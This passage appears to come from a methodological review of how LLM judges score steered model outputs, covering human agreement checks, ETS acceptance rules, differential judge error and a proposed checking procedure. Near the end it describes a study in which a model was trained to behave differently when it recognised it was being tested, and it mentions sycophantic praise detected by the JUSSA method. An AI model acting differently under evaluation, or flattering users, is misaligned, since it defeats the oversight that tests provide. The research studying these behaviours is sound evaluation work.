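| Trained to imitate prompted activations | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Trained to make prompted responses likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The order of the methods reverses completely between the two columns. The differences at a coherence of 80 are small, but the simplest method is clearly the worst at the stricter target. Testing at only one target would not have revealed this reversal. Outputs with the same average coherence can also be very different, because an average of 80 could come from answers that all score 80 or from a mixture of four-fifths perfect answers and one-fifth gibberish.

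*Steering Without Breaking* filters whole settings instead of single texts. The researchers chose the strength with the strongest effect among those that kept average fluency at or above half the unsteered level. This is a loose requirement because their fluency scale starts at 1. One model, DREAM, scored 3.75 without steering, so its average could fall to 1.88. When the researchers steered several attributes at once, their own method's reported average fluency on DREAM was 1.34, so at least some of the selected settings must have failed the requirement.

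### Labels for success and failure

A judge can give each output a single label instead of scoring coherence and the concept separately. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano label about 1.4 million outputs from three small models, using combinations of 150 concepts, 50 prompts, two steering methods and many strengths. The judge labeled an output under-steered if it was coherent but lacked the concept, successful if it included the concept and still answered the prompt, and over-steered if it was empty, nonsensical or failed to answer the prompt.

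These labels need a rule for texts that fit two descriptions. The carrot loop, for example, is full of the concept but isn't a proper answer, and under this rubric it is over-steered. The labels also imply a cause that the judge can't observe. A small model may produce nonsense without steering, and the judge would still call the output over-steered. Accuracy isn't one of the criteria, so a successful output may be factually wrong.

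Three people checked 600 randomly chosen outputs, 100 for each combination of model and method, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (kappa 0.83). But many of the concepts were easy to recognise, such as writing in uppercase or including emojis. The researchers had rejected AxBench's concepts as too specific for their purposes. Only 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and method, so the sample probably contained about 110 successes. Agreement could have been weaker on those, and a single kappa would not show it.

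*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used similar labels to study why the same steering vector works on some prompts and not others. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each output normal, concept-related or corrupted. One person then labelled 102 outputs using the same definitions and agreed with the judge on 96 of them (94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97%).

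The published figures imply that all six disagreements involved the normal label. The judge labeled two concept-related and two corrupted texts as normal, and gave two normal texts another label. It never mixed up concept-related and corrupted text, which is encouraging because that mistake would count a loop as a success.

However, the researchers balanced the sample across the judge's labels, and half of it was text the judge had labeled corrupted. That label was the most reliable, correct 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the normal label. Light steering would produce a different mix. If the judge labeled 80% of outputs normal, 15% concept-related and 5% corrupted, and each label stayed as reliable as in the sample, overall accuracy would be about 87%.

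The outputs were also at most 32 tokens long, or roughly two sentences, so a response that starts well but begins to loop in its second paragraph would have counted as a success.

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly the share of concept-related outputs rose with steering strength. Some judge errors do little harm to this measurement. If the judge recognises 90% of concept-related texts and wrongly finds the concept in 5% of the others at every steering strength, each slope shrinks to 85% of its true value and the ranking of the vectors by slope stays the same. But if the judge misses more concepts as the text gets stranger, it will underestimate the slope most for vectors that produce strange text at low steering strengths.

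### Whether a steered text shows more of a strategy

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models towards one of five strategies, such as backtracking from a mistake or checking a conclusion by another method. Starting from the same partly finished reasoning, the model wrote 512 more tokens with steering and 512 without. A judge then compared the two continuations and decided whether the steered one showed the strategy more explicitly.

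Comparing each text with an unsteered version accounts for prompts that already encourage the strategy. But a "yes" from the judge means only that the strategy became more explicit. The model might write that it is checking its work but check it badly, so the researchers tested separately whether steering could correct wrong answers. They avoided repetitive text by lowering the steering strength until the repetition stopped. This removes the need for a coherence filter but doesn't catch other kinds of damage.

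GPT-4o alone chose which sparse-autoencoder feature to use for each strategy, based on 50 validation responses. On new responses, the researchers used a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each wrong 15% of the time produce a wrong majority 6% of the time. If they all mistake the phrase "let me verify" for real verification, voting won't help. GPT-4o also had one of the three votes on features it had selected, although the researchers ran a further check without it.

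### Are categories easier to judge than grades?

The next table compares these human checks with the earlier one in *Steering Without Breaking*, which covered text from diffusion models. Figures marked "est." are estimates.

| Task | Judge's options | Texts and people | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering outcome (Fan and colleagues) | Under-steered, successful, over-steered | 600 texts, three annotators | 89% (est.) | 0.83 |
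| Corruption (Gao and colleagues) | Normal, concept-related, corrupted | 102 texts, one annotator | 94% | 0.91 (est.) |
| Reasoning strategy (Fang and colleagues) | Steered text shows it more, or doesn't | Human annotators | 82% | 0.44–0.64 (est.) |
| Sentiment and topic (*Steering Without Breaking*) | Attribute scores | 100 texts, two researchers | 99% and 97% | – |
| Fluency (*Steering Without Breaking*) | Five levels | 100 texts, two researchers | 73% | 0.66 (est.) |

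The kappa of 0.83 reported for steering outcomes and the agreement rate of 0.82 reported for reasoning strategies are not directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is common when raters have only two options. If both the judge and the people said "yes" half the time, 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64, and if they said "yes" 80% of the time, it would give 0.44. For steering outcomes, the kappa of 0.83 corresponds to an estimated 89% raw agreement, assuming that 18% of the sample was successful and the failures were evenly split.

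The clearest evidence that categories are easier to judge comes from the diffusion study, because the same people checked sentiment, topic and fluency in the same way. But part of the gap in agreement could come from the number of options. If all 27 fluency disagreements per 100 texts were by one level and spread evenly along the scale, merging the levels into "poor" (1 or 2) and "acceptable" (3 to 5) would leave only about seven. Kappa would rise from 0.66 to about 0.86 with the same ratings. The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale, though. If they were all between levels 2 and 3 or levels 3 and 4, kappa after merging would be about 0.72.

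Merging levels would also discard information that researchers sometimes need. The diffusion researchers argue that mid-range disagreements matter little for removing bad settings, since only very low scores fail the test. But mid-range scores do matter when they compare methods. On the LLaDA model, their steering schedule averaged 2.97 for fluency and constant steering averaged 2.56, both near the middle of the scale.

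A small number of options doesn't guarantee high agreement. The choice about reasoning strategies has only two options, but its estimated kappa is lower than that for five levels of fluency, probably because "more explicitly" is a matter of degree. Graded scores can also produce high agreement. In the June study by Macocco and colleagues, the kappa for toxicity on a three-point scale was 0.86. Agreement seems to be highest when the text contains something specific to look for, such as an emoji, an insult or obvious gibberish, but these studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

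### When the judge's labels become the truth

Fan and colleagues used their labelled outputs to train SteerBoost, a classifier that predicts, after the model has written only a few tokens, whether steering will succeed. It measures how far the model's activations move when the steering vector is added and how closely that change follows the vector's direction, then combines these measurements using many small decision trees.

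SteerBoost had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts left out of training. F1 combines how many cases of a label the classifier finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label, and macro-F1 averages this over the three labels. Over-steering was easiest to predict, and SteerBoost found 87% to 93% of cases. It mistook 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering.

GPT-5-nano labelled both the training and the test data, so the score measures how well SteerBoost predicts that judge's labels. Suppose the judge wrongly labels every very short answer as over-steered. SteerBoost could learn to detect that a short answer is coming, and the test would count its predictions as correct. Testing on new concepts doesn't solve this, because the same judge labelled those outputs too.

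The problem is limited because, judging by the human check, people would have given most outputs the same label as the judge. Random labelling errors could even make SteerBoost look worse than it is. A direct test would score SteerBoost against the existing human labels. About a fifth of the concepts were left out of training, so around 120 of the 600 human-checked outputs should be suitable.

Small judging errors matter more when SteerBoost guides a search for the best strength, because the search counts as successful if the judge accepts the output at any strength tried. Suppose no strength works for a certain prompt and concept, but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed outputs. If these errors are independent, a full search over 45 strengths has a 60% chance of finding a false success, and a search limited to 20 has a 33% chance. Errors at neighbouring strengths are probably related,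 which would lower both figures. Fan and colleagues report that SteerBoost's 20 best guesses achieved about 98% of the full search's success rate while generating only 11% as many tokens, though of these two results, only the success rate depends on the judge.

The researchers also used the judge to exclude combinations of prompt and concept in which the unsteered output already counted as a success, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. If the judge missed the formal tone there but noticed it in a steered output, the dataset would wrongly record the tone as an effect of steering.

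In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, judge scores also shaped the steering methods. They trained the methods on responses from a prompted model, keeping only those that scored at least 50 for both coherence and the trait. During training, they set each example's steering strength to its trait score. The same judges then scored the final outputs. If the judges overrate a certain style, a steering method can learn that style and score higher for it, while the prompted model it is compared with had no such training.

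The experiment on formatting instructions provides a partial check, because a script determined whether the model had followed them. The version of A-PSR that beat prompting on character traits for all three models did worse than prompting on formatting for all four. Heyman and Vandeputte have a good explanation other than judge bias, that some instructions are too complex for their method or require a specific number, such as how many sections to write. When they left out the instructions that needed such details, another version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of judge bias, but it shows why it helps to have at least one result that doesn't depend on a learned judge.

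### Using steering to help a judge

JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives) uses steering to help a judge evaluate ordinary text, which reverses the usual arrangement. Subtle dishonesty is hard to recognise in a single answer. If a user shares a business plan and the model calls it promising, the judge may be unable to determine whether the praise is sincere. JUSSA steers the model towards honesty, generates a second answer to the same question and gives it to the judge for comparison. If the steered answer mentions that the plan has no source of income, the omission in the original is easier to see.

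The method assumes that the edit made the answer more honest and changed little else. Steering for honesty might also make the model harsher, more cautious or less knowledgeable. If the steered answer invents a flaw in a sound business plan, the judge could wrongly conclude that the original answer was flattery. If the steered answer is only blunter, the judge might mistake the original answer's politeness for dishonesty.

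Researchers could test the assumption by replacing the steered answer with a second unsteered answer, or with one steered by a random vector of the same size. If these help the judge just as much, the benefit comes from having any alternative to compare, not from honesty. They would also need to include answers that people consider honest and count how often the steered alternative leads the judge to call them dishonest.

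## Checks to run before trusting a judge on a modified model

Before using a grading program, testing companies compare its scores with people's and apply numerical limits. The best-known limits come from ETS's guidelines for high-stakes tests, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The guidelines would need adapting for steering research, but they already show which figures a steering study should report.

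### ETS's acceptance rules

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the three limits that testing programmes commonly take from the guidelines:

- The program's scores should have a quadratic kappa or a correlation of at least 0.70 with people's scores.
- That agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
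- The program's average score should be less than 0.15 standard deviations from people's average.

A correlation of 0.70 means the program's scores account for about half of the variance in people's scores (0.70² = 0.49). The limits are conventions, though. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) calls the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary" and uses a looser standard because nothing important depended on the scores. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) also rejects a single threshold for all tests, because the right one depends on how people will use the scores and what harm a wrong score could do. The 2012 guidelines cover programs that complement human graders, so they may be too lenient for a study that uses only the judge's scores.

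The table applies the rules to the three human checks on steered text that used or adapted AxBench's scores. "Est." marks an estimate from published counts.

| Rule | Limit | AxBench's human check | Macocco and colleagues | Xenos and colleagues (fluency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and people | At least 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Loss compared with two people | Under 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.20 | – |
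| Difference in average score (standard deviations) | Under 0.15 | – | – | 0.45–0.66 (est.) |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different agreement statistics, and the figures for Macocco and colleagues are averages over several scores. None of the studies reported enough information to check all three rules, and each misses at least one limit.

AxBench's judge fails the first rule but passes the second, because the people in that check agreed with each other no better than the judge agreed with them. Casabianca and colleagues examine a statistic that allows for noisy human ratings, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

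PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between judge and true score ÷ variance of true scores)

The true score is the average that a text would get from a very large number of raters. Researchers can estimate PRMSE if some of the texts have two human ratings. AxBench's published correlations imply a PRMSE of at most 0.59 (0.58² ÷ 0.57), and it would be lower if the judge were too strict or too lenient. A program can also meet the usual rules and still have a low PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which a program had an excellent kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average score as the human raters, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

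### Each steering strength as a subgroup

A scoring program can meet the limits overall and still misjudge essays from a particular group. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable gaps between e-rater's average scores and human raters' on GRE essays from some demographic groups. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) recommends testing whether the program agrees with human raters equally well in every group.

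Under ETS's guidance, testers choose the groups that matter for their test. In a steering study, the obvious groups are the unsteered text and the text from each steering strength. Treating these as groups is a new proposal, but the calculation is the same as for groups of students.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes such a check. A program and human graders scored about 9.7 million answers to school reading and writing tests. The state's contractor applied the 0.15 limit and its agreement rules within seven student groups, including boys, girls and students learning English. Almost every question passed in every group. One short-answer question failed for boys and for students learning English, because the program gave the same score as the human graders too rarely.

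Even the smallest of these groups had more than 3,600 human-scored answers to each question. A steering study is likely to have far fewer. Suppose people rate 100 texts at one steering strength. If the gap between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average gap has a 95% margin of error of 0.12 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that margin is 0.17 standard deviations, which is larger than the limit of 0.15. A judge with a true error of 0.20 standard deviations would then pass more than a quarter of the time.

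The 0.15 limit also allows errors in opposite directions. A judge that scores unsteered text 0.14 standard deviations too low and steered text 0.14 too high would pass in both groups, but its estimate of the difference between them would be wrong by 0.28. Steering researchers usually want to know that difference, so they need to measure the error in it directly.

### Differential judge error

A judge's error on a text is its score minus the score that people would give. Differential judge error is the average error on steered text minus the average error on unsteered text. It affects a comparison as follows:

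apparent effect = true effect + differential judge error

A judge that is equally strict with every text has a differential error of zero.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a result that seems to come almost entirely from this kind of error. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent's output went to the other two. An LLM judge flagged every statement that contradicted the correct facts. The share of facts it flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, which made it look as if the wrong destination had spread from agent to agent.

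But the other agents were mostly reporting the mistake. An agent might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona, and the judge would flag the mention of Lisbon. Rodrigues had three judges from different companies label whether each output asserted a wrong fact or only attributed it to another source. Of 50 outputs from the other agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination.

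With the new labels, the effect splits into two parts:

0.200 (all mentions) = −0.021 (wrong facts asserted) + 0.220 (wrong facts attributed to others)

The asserted part is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper concluded from similar figures that errors spread between agents, but Rodrigues has withdrawn that claim. The evidence isn't final. Nobody has yet compared the new labels with human ones, and some later runs showed a small increase of about 0.02 in wrong facts asserted.

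A more capable judge wouldn't have solved the problem. The three new judges also found a large effect when Rodrigues counted every mention, because that is what the original instructions asked for. The error grew with the treatment, since agents can only report a colleague's mistake if they see it.

Steering can cause a similar problem. If a fluency judge gives a lower score to any sentence on an unexpected topic, it will underrate text more as steering gets stronger, because stronger steering inserts more such sentences. A judge that fails to penalize repetition would instead overrate text more as steering gets stronger.

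### Correcting a biased comparison

In this invented example, people and a judge score fluency from 0 to 2.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Judge's average | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Judge's error | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Steering lowers fluency by 0.6 points, but the judge's scores fall by only 0.2. Pooling the steered and unsteered texts would hide this problem. Across both groups, the judge averages 1.6 and people average 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.7, that difference is 0.14 standard deviations, just inside ETS's limit.

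The correction subtracts the differential error from the apparent effect, and −0.2 − 0.4 gives −0.6. In practice, the judge would score thousands of texts, and people would rate a random sample from each group to estimate its error. The 95% margin of error on the correction is about

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the gap between the judge's score and a person's, and n is the number of human-rated texts in each group. If s is 0.6 and n is 100, the margin is 0.17, so the corrected loss is between 0.43 and 0.77 points. Rating 25 texts per group would give a margin of 0.33, and rating 400 would give 0.08.

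The judge contributes less to this estimate than one might expect. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 within each group, the same 200 human ratings would give a margin of 0.19 without a judge. Using the judge with the best possible correction is equivalent to having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human ratings, where ρ is the correlation between the judge and a person within each group. That is about 1.5 times as many at AxBench's correlation of 0.58, and would be more than five times as many at a correlation of 0.9.

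Survey statisticians call the simple version of this correction a difference estimator. Regression estimators and control variates weight the judge's scores so that a poor judge has less influence on the result. Prediction-powered inference extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression slopes. These methods all depend on choosing the human-rated texts at random. If researchers pick the texts that look most interesting, or only those the judge was unsure about, they need to adjust for how they chose them.

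### A checking procedure

The table lists six checks in order. Each has a precedent in essay grading or LLM-judge research, but part of each is new and still needs testing on steered text.

| Check | Precedent | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People rate a random sample at every strength | Checks by student group | Treating strengths as groups |
| 2. Researchers plant repetition, filler and factual errors | Essays written to fool e-rater, tests of invariance and sensitivity | Planting them in steered text and comparing results by strength |
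| 3. Flags for length and repetition send texts to people | Advisory flags | Correcting for unequal flagging between strengths |
| 4. A judge from a second model family scores the same texts | Panels of several judges | Comparing differential error between families |
| 5. Researchers choose the strength on separate prompts, using a separate judge | AxBench's split of its instructions | The separate judge |
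| 6. A script or exam measures an objective outcome | Exams and formatting scripts in steering studies | Requiring one wherever the claim allows it |

**Human ratings.** Raters shouldn't know the steering strength or the judge's score. In Texas, the human graders never saw the program's score, and a second person graded a quarter of the short answers that went to people, so the state could measure how well graders agreed. With the same design, a steering researcher could check all three ETS rules at every strength and calculate the differential error. Raters and the judge need the same instructions, since otherwise a difference between their scores may come from how the instructions were worded.

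**Planted errors.** Researchers can take a real answer and repeat a paragraph, add a few generic sentences, or change a date or a reasoning step. People then rate the original and altered versions, and researchers compare the change in the human scores with the change in the judge's. Researchers should do this separately at each steering strength because the judge might, for example, take off a full point for repetition added to an unsteered answer but only 0.2 points when the answer already contains odd sentences.

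Judges that compare two answers also need to be tested with the answers in reverse order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one of their better judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order. Adding fixed, harmless padding also changed some verdicts, although it affected the stronger judges much less than the weakest one.

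Texas uses several automatic rules to flag answers. Essays of eight words or fewer get a zero, as do answers that mostly repeat the same text. Expert graders score essays on which the program's two models disagree by more than one point. They also score answers full of unfamiliar words, and gave nearly all of those a zero. The program also estimates how likely its score is to match a person's and sends the least certain tenth to people. People also scored a random tenth of all answers, which brought their share to about 28% of the total.

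Evaluators could flag steered text in a similar way, based on its length and the share of distinct words in a fixed number of tokens. Automatically giving flagged text a zero would be risky, because some repetition is intentional, as in a song with a chorus.

Flagging texts for human review can also bias the comparison. Suppose the judge scores every text 0.3 points lower than people would. This error cancels out when steered and unsteered texts are compared using only the judge's scores. But if people rescore the flagged texts, and 40% of steered texts and 5% of unsteered texts are flagged, the steered average rises by 0.12 points and the unsteered average by 0.015. Steering then looks about 0.1 points better than it is. To avoid this, researchers can use the random sample of human ratings to correct the judge's scores on the unflagged texts before combining them with the human scores.

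**A second judge family.** Asking the same judge several times adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang found that a small Qwen model's accuracy on an adversarial test was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. Mixing models from different families helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

A judge from another family is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If steering lowers fluency by 0.2 on one judge's scores and by 0.6 on another's, at least one judge has a differential error, and people can read the texts on which the two disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence because judges can share an error. In Rodrigues's study, judges from three companies all produced the same misleading effect when instructed to count every mention.

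Averaging two judges can work if their errors cancel. On one of the Texas essay questions, one model scored spelling and grammar 0.23 standard deviations too high and its partner scored them 0.09 too low, and their combined score was only 0.07 too high. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, reports the same pattern in research on combining human and machine scoring. Systematic bias caused more error than random inconsistency, and combining the two helped most when their biases were opposite. For a steering comparison, though, the biases would have to change by equal and opposite amounts as steering gets stronger, and only human ratings can show whether they do.

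**Choosing the strength.** AxBench chooses the steering strength on one set of prompts and reports results on another. This prevents a strength that scored well by luck from inflating the results, but it doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors. Choosing with one judge and reporting with another, whose scores are corrected using human ratings, would reduce those errors too. For example, if the first judge overrates text with headings, it may still favor a strength that produces them, but the second judge and the human raters won't necessarily score that text higher. This protection is incomplete if both judges share the same bias.

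**Objective outcomes.** Some effects can be measured without a learned judge. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), researchers trained a model to write more Python type hints when it recognised that someone was testing it. Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of data each part handles. The researchers then added a steering vector, computed from the model before this training, and the model behaved as if it were in ordinary use even when the prompt contained signs of a test.

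A script can count type hints, and damaged prose can't distort the count as it might mislead a judge. But the count doesn't show whether the code still works. A steered model that wrote broken code without type hints would appear to be a success, so researchers would also have to run the code on test cases. Williamson and colleagues include both agreement with people and comparison with independent measures among the main kinds of evidence for automated scores.

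### Reliability statistics that can mislead

Collecting human ratings is slow, so it is tempting to look for a statistic that needs only the judge's own scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow one from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's hidden ability from answers to questions that differ in difficulty. Choi and colleagues treat each text as the student and each version of the judge's prompt as a question. They make versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, then estimate the hidden quality of each text with this formula:

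P(score of k or more) = σ(a(q − b))

Here σ is the same function as in the formula for reward models, and q is the text's hidden quality. The parameter a measures how sharply this version of the prompt separates good texts from bad ones, and b is the quality at which the probability of a score of k or more is 50%.

A judge passes if its measurements vary by less than 10% between versions and its reliability is above 0.7. Reliability is the variance in estimated quality divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty in the estimates. Only judges that pass are compared with people.

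This is a sensible test of whether trivial changes to a prompt affect the scores. It can't show that the scores are right, because a judge can make the same mistake under every version. For example, the judge that missed the carrot loop and gave it a 4 would seem perfectly consistent if it gave loops a 4 under every version.

The limit on reliability is harder to interpret for steered text, because reliability depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose the uncertainty has a variance of 0.2. If the estimated quality of the texts has a variance of 0.8, reliability is 0.8 and the judge passes. On a set of similar texts with a variance of 0.2, the same judge has a reliability of 0.5 and fails. Light steering often leaves nearly all responses fluent, which would lower the reliability, and adding some obviously broken text would raise it again, although neither change makes the judge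 better or worse.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes this objection to the 0.7 limit and tests three older statistics. The simplest, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers that Zhu built to contain known facts, with ten checklist items per answer. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a value that looks like poor reliability came almost entirely from the answers and the checklist. In simulations, the same rate of judge errors gave KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

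Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that its mistakes were nearly all too generous, which KR-20 couldn't show. The judge accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct labels as well as on the judge's, to see what a perfect judge would score. For steered text, getting correct labels still requires human ratings or answers with known faults, so these statistics can't replace the first two checks.

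### Human raters make mistakes too

Human ratings are the standard for all these corrections, but they can also be biased. Zhang lists common errors among essay graders. Some graders are consistently harsh or lenient, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Their impression of one quality can affect the score they give another, and their standards can change over time or after an unusual essay.

Several of these errors could differ between steered and unsteered text. After reading five looping texts in a row, a rater may give an ordinary paragraph a higher score than usual, so the texts should come in random order. A rater who dislikes an irrelevant remark about carrots may also lower the fluency score. Showing the response on its own first, as Xenos and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If people mark down steered text unfairly, the correction will transfer their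 bias to the judge's results.

People are also unreliable judges of facts they don't know. A volunteer can recognise repetition but may not notice a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer. Judging accuracy requires experts or reference answers.

### When fewer checks are enough

The full procedure can be expensive. Testing 100 texts at each of five steering strengths, plus 100 unsteered texts, takes 600 ratings, not counting second opinions or planted errors. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from 1993 that scoring ten written answers cost about $30. At that price, the ratings would cost $1,800, and long or technical answers would cost more.

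Researchers who replace the judge can reuse the human ratings. They only need to have the new judge score the same texts, then recalculate its error at every steering strength. A new steering method requires new ratings, because it may damage text in a different way. Texas refits its grading models each year on that year's answers, even when the previous models performed well.

A large effect needs less checking than a small one. Suppose a judge scores two steering methods 1.2 points apart on a scale of 0 to 2. Rating 25 texts from each method would measure the differential error to within about 0.33 points, which is enough to confirm which method is better unless the measured error is close to 0.9 or more. The same sample would be too small to confirm a difference of 0.1 points.

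Researchers can also run fewer checks on a judge when they use it to search for promising vectors. For example, they could use a judge and the flags to narrow 500 vectors to ten, then have people rate text from those ten. The judge may reject some good vectors, but people will have checked the ones the researchers recommend. But the researchers shouldn't report the judge's average score for all 500 as a measure of how well steering works, because nobody has checked most of those scores.

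If judge errors change gradually with steering strength, it may be enough to rate unsteered text, text at the chosen strength and text at the next strength up, which halves the number of ratings. Rating the higher strength shows whether the judge starts to fail just beyond the chosen setting. If the claim concerns only something a script can count, such as type hints, having a person read a few dozen texts may be enough to rule out obvious damage.

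Small samples cannot show that steering does no harm. Even if the estimated fluency loss is zero, the margin of error must be below 0.1 points to rule out a loss of more than 0.1. If judge errors have the same spread as before, this requires about 280 human-rated texts in each group. A claim of no harm also requires a separate test for lost knowledge.
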